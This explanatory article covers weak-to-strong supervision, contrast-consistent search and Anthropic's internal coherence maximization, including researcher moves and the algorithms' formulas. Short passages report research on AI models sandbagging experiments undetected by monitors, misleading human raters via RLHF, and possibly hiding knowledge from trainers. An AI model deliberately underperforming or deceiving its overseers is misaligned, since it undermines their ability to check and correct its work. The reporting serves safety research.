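# Weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation at Anthropic after 2024

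## The problem of supervising models stronger than their supervisors

In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable model learns from labels produced by a less capable one, in the hope that it will end up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an experimental stand-in for a problem they expected to face later, when people may have to train and check AI systems that outperform them. It is a small branch of scalable oversight, which covers the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided and the methods for tackling it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the branch has between 2 and 20 full-time researchers. Several of the 2023 authors later moved to Anthropic, where research has since tried to do without human labels altogether.

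### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing. From this it learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some of these are demonstrations, in which people write the answers they want and the model learns to imitate them.

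The other main ingredient is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A:

chance that B wins = σ(r(B) − r(A))

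The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a 50% chance and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters never see most of those answers. The reward model scores them in the raters' place, and it reproduces the raters' blind spots as well as their preferences.

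### Where human labels stop being a guide

This works well as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a talk that shares its title with the 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns gave the example of a short piece of code that doubles a number, which anyone who reads it can check. A much more capable model might instead write a million lines. Any labels people give that code are partly guesses, because they cannot tell whether it does what the user wanted, whether the model describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

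Demonstrations and ratings fail in different ways when a model is stronger than its supervisors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) says that a model trained to imitate people reproduces their misconceptions, while a model trained on ratings may output errors that the raters miss. It argues that larger models alone would probably not fix this, because the fault lies in what the training rewards. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said in a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that RLHF "just won't scale" because it assumes that humans understand in detail what the system is doing.

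Some methods try to improve the supervision, for instance by having one AI model criticise another's work or by splitting a hard problem into parts that people can check. Weak-to-strong supervision instead trains the strong model on the flawed labels and relies on it to become more accurate than they are.

### Elicitation and teaching

The argument that a student model can outperform its supervisor depends on the difference between teaching, which gives a model new knowledge or skills, and elicitation, which gets it to use what it already has. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal grasp of whether a program does what the user asked for. The supervisor then only has to convey which question it wants answered, without explaining programming, and flawed labels might be good enough for that. If the model lacks the skill, flawed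 labels cannot supply it, and the student will at best copy the supervisor.

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers measure everything a model "knows" about a task by its score after they fine-tune it on golden labels, the benchmark's own correct answers (the paper calls them ground truth labels). Nobody can apply this working definition to a task that has no golden labels.

### Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without any labels

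A year before the weak-to-strong paper, Burns, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried to elicit a model's knowledge without any supervisor. He is the first author of both papers, and both rely on the assumption that the strong model already knows the answer. The 2022 method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text, instead of its outputs.

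CCS exploits the fact that truth has a logical shape that few other properties share. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they cannot both be false. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The method writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and this makes a contrast pair. It feeds both texts to the model and records the activations for each. The two texts differ in a trivial respect, the final word, as well as in the interesting one, so CCS subtracts from each "Yes" text the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then fits a probe, a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p(yes) and p(no). The probe's weights are the ones that make the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs,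 as small as possible:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The left-hand term rewards consistency, meaning that the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies this term perfectly, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. The right-hand term isn't enough alone either, because a probe that calls every text false satisfies it. With both terms, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the probe that always gives 0.5 and 1 for the probe that calls everything false. To answer the question, CCS averages p(yes) with 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 here, and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

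Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets of two-choice questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for a strong version of asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on golden labels. These averages leave out one model, T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which suggests that the method had found something more general than a quirk of one benchmark. The researchers also put a run of wrongly answered questions before the real ones. UnifiedQA was the most affected model, and its accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS held steady, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The odd format may have caused the drop, since the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the result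 doesn't clearly show that CCS can recover what a model knows when the model answers falsely.

CCS is trained without labels, but its loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer scores just as well. Burns and colleagues took the better of the two readings on each test set, which uses golden labels for one bit of information, though they sketched a way to choose without labels. CCS also needs a model that works out whether a text is true while reading it, and they did not know when models do this. Later papers, including *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), argue that the feature CCS finds need not be knowledge.

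### The 2023 experiment

No superhuman model was available to test on in 2023, and had there been one, people would not have known how to grade it. The Superalignment team's answer was to shift the whole problem down a level. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, a large model takes the place of the superhuman one, and the researchers, who know the correct answers, can grade the result. The team used base models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. When the paper mentions a "GPT-2-level" supervisor it means a member of this family of about that ability, not GPT-2 itself. For each task the procedure had three steps:

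1. Fine-tune a small model on golden labels for one part of the data, then have it label another part. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on golden labels instead. Its score is the ceiling.

The team then asked how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered, and named the answer performance gap recovered (PGR):

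PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6, or 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. Because the PGR is a ratio, small changes in student accuracy change it a lot when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

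The tasks came in three families. The largest had 22 standard language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. In the chess family, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The last family used the company's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models, and the model had to predict which of two answers a human rater had preferred.

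With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting. On the language benchmarks they closed more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often closed more than half. Encouragingly, PGR on these tasks rose with the size of the student. In chess, PGR instead fell as the student grew. It passed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size and was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors even played worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On reward modelling, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results because RLHF depends on reward models, and the team concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

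### Keeping the student from copying mistakes

A student that fits its weak labels perfectly reproduces its supervisor's errors, and its PGR is zero. The team saw students overfit in this way during training. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language benchmarks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires golden labels, so this does not count as a method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that a strong model should not be trained excessively on weak labels, and adds that the quality of the weak supervisor limits how well the student can perform.

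The team's main countermeasure was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from a target. The "own verdict" is the student's current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student clearly leans towards "correct", an α of 0.75 gives a blended target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor instead of weakening it.

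On the language benchmarks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. According to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, GPT-4 trained under a GPT-2-level supervisor performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students and did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. It also uses a little outside knowledge, because the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits benchmarks that the team had balanced beforehand. The team reports that balancing the batches this way made little difference in most settings and a significant one in a few, and that it is practical only for tasks with a handful of possible answers.

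In chess, the team tried bootstrapping, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one again, up to the strong student. This worked better than having the small model supervise the strong student directly, especially for larger students, but bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the team first trained the models to continue the ChatGPT conversations without using the raters' preferences. This made the task more salient, meaning that the relevant concept stood out more to the model, and raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the illegitimate early stopping brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. No method the team tried worked in all three task families.

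People have an advantage over a small model as supervisors because they label easy questions correctly and mostly know which questions are easy. In his post on the paper, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the eventual aim as training a model on questions that humans can answer so that it extends the concept of truth to questions that they cannot. This is called easy-to-hard generalization, and the paper's early results on it are mixed. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well on the full test. On chess, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles below various difficulty ratings, but the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than they did without fine-tuning.

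### Where the analogy breaks

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment probably overstates how well the method would work on superhuman models. One is that a future model supervised by people may copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily than the students in the experiment did. Superhuman models will have read an immense amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. GPT-4 has had no comparable training in the mistakes of small models, and larger students in the experiment agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did.

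To test what happens when copying is easy, the team added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's verdict, so that the student could read off the weak label. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 in the ordinary setting. With the confidence loss it dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046, and results varied widely between tasks. Other experiments held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and varied the kind of mistake. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, which human errors seldom are, but little better than their supervisor when the errors had a pattern that was easy to fit. These cases are artificial, and the one with the verdict in the question is deliberately extreme, but they indicate that a high PGR depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as the number.

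The other respect is what the paper calls pretraining leakage. The student had very likely met many of its test questions, or something close to them, in its training text. Simple science questions and their answers, for example, are all over the internet. The knowledge people would most want from a superhuman model may never have been written down, and it could be much harder to draw out. In the paper's own comparisons, showing the largest models five worked examples in the prompt did about as well on many language tasks as fine-tuning them on golden labels, which suggests that the knowledge being tested was already easy to draw out.

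The team tested image classification to see whether the effect holds without leakage. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of a set of images correctly. The students were two vision models that had learned from unlabelled images and had never seen a category name. The stronger one reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. This is decent evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge the model was never explicitly taught. But people can recognise the objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test the case that matters, where people can't reliably judge the answers.

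The plan behind the experiments also assumes that the student has no reason to hide what it knows. Burns and colleagues assume that a future base model will be highly intelligent but will lack long-term goals of its own, and so will not start out deceiving its trainers. They say that researchers still need to test this assumption.

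## Who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and what they set out to do

In mid-2023 OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. Jan Leike discussed the plan with Filan: build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then have it solve the rest of the problem. The weak-to-strong paper came out that December. By May 2024, Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reports that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, and quotes Leike's complaint that safety there "has taken a backseat to shiny products".

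### Leike's new team

Leike joined Anthropic in the last week of May 2024. He wrote on X that he had come to "continue the superalignment mission", and that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research on aligning AI. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one. According to Data Phoenix, an AI industry newsletter, Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company's existing scalable oversight researchers would report to Leike.

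Anthropic had already published related research before he joined. The index of its *Alignment Science Blog* includes a July 2022 paper on whether language models can judge the truth of their own statements, and a November 2022 paper on how people can use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. The July paper bears on the main assumption behind weak-to-strong supervision and came out more than a year before OpenAI's experiment, so some of the ideas that seem to have come from OpenAI may already have been present at Anthropic.

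Leike gives a fuller account of his aims in the March 2025 version of his personal page, when he was co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He describes the "hard problem of alignment" as how to train AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly. He says his team researches how to align an automated alignment researcher, and lists its topics as scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

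Automated research was one of three topics in the 2024 announcement, but on the 2025 page it is the goal, and weak-to-strong generalization is one way to reach it. The 2025 page is closer to the original OpenAI plan. People who rely on an AI to do research may not be able to check its work, which puts them in the position of the supervisor in the 2023 experiment. Leike doesn't rank the topics on the page or say how much of the team works on each.

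### Burns, Kirchner and the rest of the 2023 authors

Collin Burns, the first author of the December 2023 weak-to-strong paper, joined Anthropic about half a year after Leike. MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology, reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of technical staff there since December 2024. Six months after he joined, Anthropic published internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm that has a base model label its own training examples.

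By April 2026 he had left Anthropic for the US Commerce Department, which had picked him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier AI models for the government. He held the post for a few days at most, and accounts of how he lost it differ. According to a department official and sources familiar with the matter, cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026), the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cited a report by The Hill that the White House had pushed him out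 four days after he started. All three accounts could describe the same week, since a director four days into the job may well still be onboarding, but the department's version omits the reason the other two give. None of the three reports gives the date Burns left Anthropic or says where he went after CAISI, and his employer in late 2026 remains unconfirmed.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, third author on the 2023 paper, also moved to Anthropic, but no announcement or profile documents the move, and its date is unconfirmed. The evidence for his research there is two studies of AI agents that the company published in 2026. He is the fourth of five authors on the April study and the last of three on the August one. The last author on a machine learning paper is usually the senior researcher who supervised the project, so he was probably supervising by August. Leike was the last author on the April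 study, which is the latest dated evidence of his involvement in this line of work.

The 2023 paper has twelve authors, according to ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers. Besides Burns, Kirchner and Leike, they are Pavel Izmailov, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Ilya Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu. None of these nine is an author on the Anthropic studies of unsupervised elicitation or on the two agent studies. Any of them could still have joined Anthropic and published on something else, or published nothing, so the record shows only that at least three of the twelve moved there.

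Other people also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but are not part of this history. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, worked briefly at Anthropic before joining Mira Murati's startup, according to Goldman's February 2025 report, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint at Anthropic*. He did not co-write the weak-to-strong paper, but he was a coauthor with Leike on a 2025 paper about measuring how much latent capability researchers can elicit from language models. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and spent her last year there working on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency. She has since joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A researcher's move between the two companies is therefore weak evidence about which research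 moved with them.

### Who wrote the Anthropic papers

Author lists are better evidence, because they tie a person to a particular piece of work, and five Anthropic-linked studies are relevant. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced the ICM algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (June 2025). Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later studied which of its components mattered. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ICM and related methods on data designed to be difficult for them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to work on the 2023 problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train bad behaviour such as deception and sycophancy out of a model.

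| Study | Authors | First author | Last author | Also on the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (weak-to-strong, 2023) | 12 | Burns | Wu | all |
| Wen and colleagues (ICM) | 13 | Wen | Leike | Burns, Leike |
| Shrivastava and colleagues (ICM taken apart) | 6 | Shrivastava | Roger | none |
| Canavan and colleagues (stress tests) | 5 | Canavan | Roger | none |
| Wen and colleagues (agents, April 2026) | 5 | Wen | Leike | Kirchner, Leike |
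| Chen and colleagues (agents, August 2026) | 3 | Chen | Kirchner | Kirchner |

Yining Chen of the 2023 paper, Yanda Chen of the revised ICM paper and Chen Yueh-Han of the August study are three different people.

No author of the 2023 paper is the first author of any of the later studies. Jiaxin Wen connects most of them, having led the ICM work, shared first authorship of the April study with Liang Qiu, and been second author of the August one. Wen had a related interest in where human supervision fails, and was first author of the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which is cited in the revised ICM paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Four of the ICM authors (Wen, Ethan Perez, He He and Shi Feng) had worked on the 2024 paper, twice as many as had worked on weak-to-strong generalization. Judged by names alone,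 ICM comes at least as much from research on how models exploit their raters as from the Superalignment team.

Fabien Roger of Anthropic is the other recurring name. He is the last author of both studies that test ICM and a co-author of the revised ICM paper, though not of the original announcement. The studies come from people with no stake in the 2023 paper, but Roger's work on the ICM paper makes the tests less independent. He has little reason to exaggerate the faults of work he co-authored, but he may share some of its assumptions.

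Much of the work also comes from people on temporary research programmes. Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot to speed up AI safety research and develop new researchers. MATS, a separate programme, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Callum Canavan and Aditya Shrivastava, the first two authors listed on the stress-test paper, belonged to both programmes. A third author, Jonathan Michala, was at MATS, so only Allison Qi and Roger list Anthropic as their sole affiliation. The August agent study and part of the April study were done during the Fellows Program. The ICM paper was more of a company project. Its revised version has fifteen authors, ten of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation. The other five come from two universities, the funder Schmidt Sciences and the research centre Constellation, or work independently.

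Leike said in 2024 that his team would work on weak-to-strong generalization and automated research, and the April 2026 study, which he co-authored, combines the two. Wen and colleagues define their problem as training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which is nearly the same as the 2023 problem. The people, the stated aim and the research question all match, so this work clearly continues the earlier research.

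The case of ICM is less clear. Leike's authorship is weak evidence, because he co-leads the team and his publications at Anthropic range as far as defences against jailbreaks. Burns's is stronger, because he was also first author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, which, like ICM, uses logical consistency. But Burns is ninth of thirteen authors on the original announcement, which appeared only six months after he joined Anthropic, and the list doesn't show whether he proposed the idea, advised on it or joined late. The ICM paper describes unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak human supervision altogether. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the two methods work.

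Publication dates are also a poor guide. ML Anthology lists Leike on a 2025 conference paper with Gao, Sutskever and Wu, about a year after he left OpenAI. The date more likely reflects slow conference publication than continued work with his old colleagues after he changed employers.

### How high weak-to-strong work ranks at Anthropic

In January 2025 Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which its blog describes as a collection of problems on which it would like to see progress. The list shows what Anthropic considers worth doing, but it is a poor guide to how the company divides its own effort. The blog's contents are a better, though still rough, measure of that.

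Between June 2024, just after Leike arrived, and July 2026, the index lists more than sixty entries. Three are mainly about supervising a model with weak, easy or missing labels: the ICM announcement, the stress tests and the April 2026 agent study. Far more are about catching models that misbehave, through audits, monitoring and tests for hidden goals or sabotage. One post from April 2025 argues that even if researchers can't solve alignment, they can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment. By contrast, Burns and colleagues hoped in 2023 that flawed supervision would be enough to bring out good behaviour in the first place. Counting posts is a crude measure, since posts represent very different amounts of work and some research never reaches the blog. Still, at three entries in more than sixty, weak-to-strong supervision is a minor part of what Anthropic publishes on alignment,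 even though its alignment co-lead named it as one of his three topics.

Automated research takes up more of the index. Besides the April study, there are posts on agents that audit other models and on an agent that fixes safety failures with little human help. Other posts address a danger particular to this approach, that an AI researcher might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A March 2025 post reports that models of the time could sandbag machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing, and a June 2026 post covers sandbagging on alignment research. Burns and colleagues had assumed that their student model would have no reason to hide what it knew, but Anthropic's researchers treat the equivalent assumption about automated researchers as something to test.

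The reason for automating the research has also become more practical. In 2023 the plan was for an AI researcher to solve the parts of alignment that people could not. In the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues justify automation by saying that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. After the August study, Anthropic said it would keep improving its measurements of subtle failures and would study automated alignment training on production-grade models. Those plans depend on failures that researchers can already measure, whereas the 2023 experiment was meant to prepare for tasks on which people can't tell whether a model has succeeded.

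## How internal coherence maximization labels data without human answers

Like the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment, internal coherence maximization (ICM) assumes that the model already has the concept people want it to use, but it has no weaker supervisor. Wen and colleagues have the base model label the examples, and search for the set of labels that the model can best predict as a whole. They then fine-tune the model on those labels or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

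### What people still supply

ICM needs unlabelled examples, each rewritten as a claim that is either true or false. TruthfulQA, one of the paper's benchmarks, consists of questions that people often answer wrongly. One question is which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and the claim to judge is that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. The prompt gives the question and the claim and ends with the words "I think this Claim is". ICM uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word.

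Other tasks use the same format. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the claim is a worked solution. For Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

A person has to word the claim, which is the model's only description of the task. People also write the rules for which labels contradict each other. Wen and colleagues accept that ICM still needs this kind of human input, because it gives developers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

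### The score

ICM rates a set of labelled examples, D, with a single number:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it for three claims A, B and C, ICM builds three prompts. One shows B and C with their labels and asks about A, another shows A and C and asks about B, and the last shows A and B and asks about C. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the labels in D:

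P(D) = Σ log p(label of example i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

A label the model gives probability 1 adds 0 to P(D), a label at 0.9 adds −0.105, and a label at 0.5 adds −0.693, using natural logarithms. P(D) is therefore never positive, and it is close to zero only if the model can infer each label from the others. The hope is that this happens when all the labels follow one concept that the model understands, such as whether a sum is correct.

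Giving every example the same label also raises P(D), because a language model that has just read a long run of "True" tends to predict "True" again. The other term, I(D), is meant to block this shortcut by penalizing contradictions. In GSM8K, two solutions to one problem cannot both be True if they reach different answers. In Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True.

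Taken literally, the Alpaca rule allows both claims to be False, so labeling every claim False would break no rule. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, avoids this in its own simplified methods, which label the claim the model rates higher as True and the other as False.

The rule for TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with the claim that ICM uses no outside answers. Wen and colleagues describe it as forbidding two different answers to one question from both being labelled correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule ICM actually applied was built from the golden labels. Answers with the same golden label had to receive the same label, and answers with opposite golden labels had to receive opposite labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the answers London,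 Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a golden label. ICM must therefore mark all four True or all four False, so if the model marks London False because it is a capital, the other three must be False too. The rule reveals which answers share a golden label, but not whether that label is True or False.

The paper introduces a function c that "checks" whether two labels are consistent, but I(D) sums c to count violations, so code for I(D) needs c to equal 1 for a contradiction. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each contradiction twice.

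### Why the penalty is not enough

An appendix to the revised paper illustrates ICM with four statements about harmlessness. Suppose they form two pairs. Statement 1 is that response A to a request is more harmless than response B, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statements 3 and 4 are the same two claims about another request. If A is more harmless both times, the correct labels are True, False, True, False. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 50, its published value.

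| Labelling | Probability of each label given the other three (invented) | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The all-True labelling contains two contradictions, each counted twice, but it still scores almost 7 points higher than the correct labelling. Repeating the same label makes each one slightly easier to predict, and with α at 50 a slight gain outweighs the penalty. For example, raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 more than offsets one contradiction. Lowering α to 20 narrows the gap but does not reverse it, with the correct labelling scoring −8.4 and the all-True labelling −8.1.

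Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) alone left substantial contradictions in the labels, so they added a step that repairs them directly. When they removed logical consistency altogether, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label. This was rare on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse. They conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that logical consistency mainly keeps the search from giving every example the same label.

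### The search, step by step

Nobody can check every possible labelling. Even 100 true-or-false claims have about 10³⁰ of them, and the datasets ICM is meant for have thousands of examples. ICM instead builds up a labelling piece by piece, in a way that borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on so as not to get stuck:

1. Pick eight examples at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions between them.
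2. Pick one example, which may or may not have a label already.
3. Show the model all the other labelled examples and give the new one whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. Repair any contradictions that this label has caused.
5. Compute U for the new set. Keep the new set if its score is higher than the old one's, and otherwise keep it only with a certain probability, which falls as the search goes on.
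6. Return to step 2 until every example has a label.

Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between labelling nothing and labelling everything. With no starting labels, the model has no examples of the task, and its accuracy is close to chance. In preliminary experiments, Wen and colleagues also tried starting with every example labelled, either at random or with the model's own unaided guesses, and this often trapped the search in a poor labelling. Eight random labels include four wrong ones on average, but step 2 can revisit them later. When the researchers made all the starting labels wrong on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately. The model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean, which probably helps.

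Step 2 favours unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with an example already in the set, such as another solution to the same maths problem. The paper suggests making each of these linked examples 100 times as likely to be drawn as an unlinked one. With 10 linked examples and 1,000 unlinked ones, each draw then has an even chance of picking a linked one.

An example in the paper by Wen and colleagues shows why the repair comes before the decision in step 5. The set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labelled True, and the model now labels "5 + 5 = 10" True, which contradicts the first label. The repair step lists the consistent ways to label the two claims about 5 + 5 and chooses the one with the highest score. If the model can add, the labels are more predictable with "5 + 5 = 8" switched to False. If ICM had computed the score before the repair, the contradiction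 would have counted against the correct new label.

The pseudocode adopts the repaired labels only if they raise U(D), a condition that the prose description of the repair does not mention. In the harmlessness example, this condition would keep the wrong answer, because correcting it lowers U(D) from −14.3 to −21.1. Anyone reimplementing ICM has to choose between the two versions, and only the one without the condition is sure to remove the contradictions.

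### Accepting and rejecting labels

Step 5 depends on Δ, the score of the new set minus the score of the old one. If Δ is positive, ICM keeps the new set. If not, it keeps the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. The comment beside this line in the pseudocode reads "Reject new label by probability", but the formula gives the probability of keeping the label.

Δ is often negative, even for a good label. Every term in P(D) is zero or negative, so each additional label lowers the score unless it makes the existing labels sufficiently easier to predict. With α at 50, adding a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points. Raising the probability of a hundred existing labels from 0.900 to 0.901 would offset this by adding 5.6 points. A label with probability 0.6 lowers the score by 25.5 points, which is much harder to offset. ICM will therefore tend to accept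 examples the model labels with high confidence and reject doubtful ones until more labels are in place. Shrivastava and colleagues list this ordering, easy questions before hard ones, among the possible reasons for ICM's results.

The published temperature at step n is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n))

so 10 is the starting temperature, 0.01 the floor and 0.99 what the paper calls the cooling rate. The table gives the temperature and the resulting chance of keeping a set that lowers the score by 5 points.

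| Step n | Temperature | Chance of keeping a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 19% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 1.06 | 0.9% |

The temperature falls quickly at first and then very slowly. It is still about 1 after several thousand steps, and reaching the floor would take a number of steps more than 400 digits long, so the floor has no practical effect. Many simulated annealing programs instead multiply the temperature by the cooling rate at every step. With the same three numbers, that method would reach the floor after about 690 steps and would by then reject almost every change that lowers the score. Copying the settings without the formula could therefore produce a very different search.

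### Settings and number of steps

Wen and colleagues always start with α at 50. A large α usually gives better labels, but it also magnifies every loss of predictability, so the search may reject so many labels that it barely progresses. In that case they lower α to 30 or 20. At 20, the label at 0.9 lowers the score by 2.1 points instead of 5.3. They watch how fast the search runs on the training data to decide whether to lower α, and don't use any golden labels.

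*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that, when labelling 128 examples, ICM needs an average of 2.0 iterations per label for Alpaca, 2.5 for TruthfulQA and 3.9 for GSM8K. A run of that size therefore takes roughly 260 to 500 iterations and ends at a temperature of about 1.4 to 1.5. The pseudocode loops only once per example, so a program that follows it exactly will stop before every example has a label. An earlier version of the paper gave the same averages as forward passes (single runs of the model), but one iteration takes many forward passes because computing P(D) requires a separate prompt for every label in the set.

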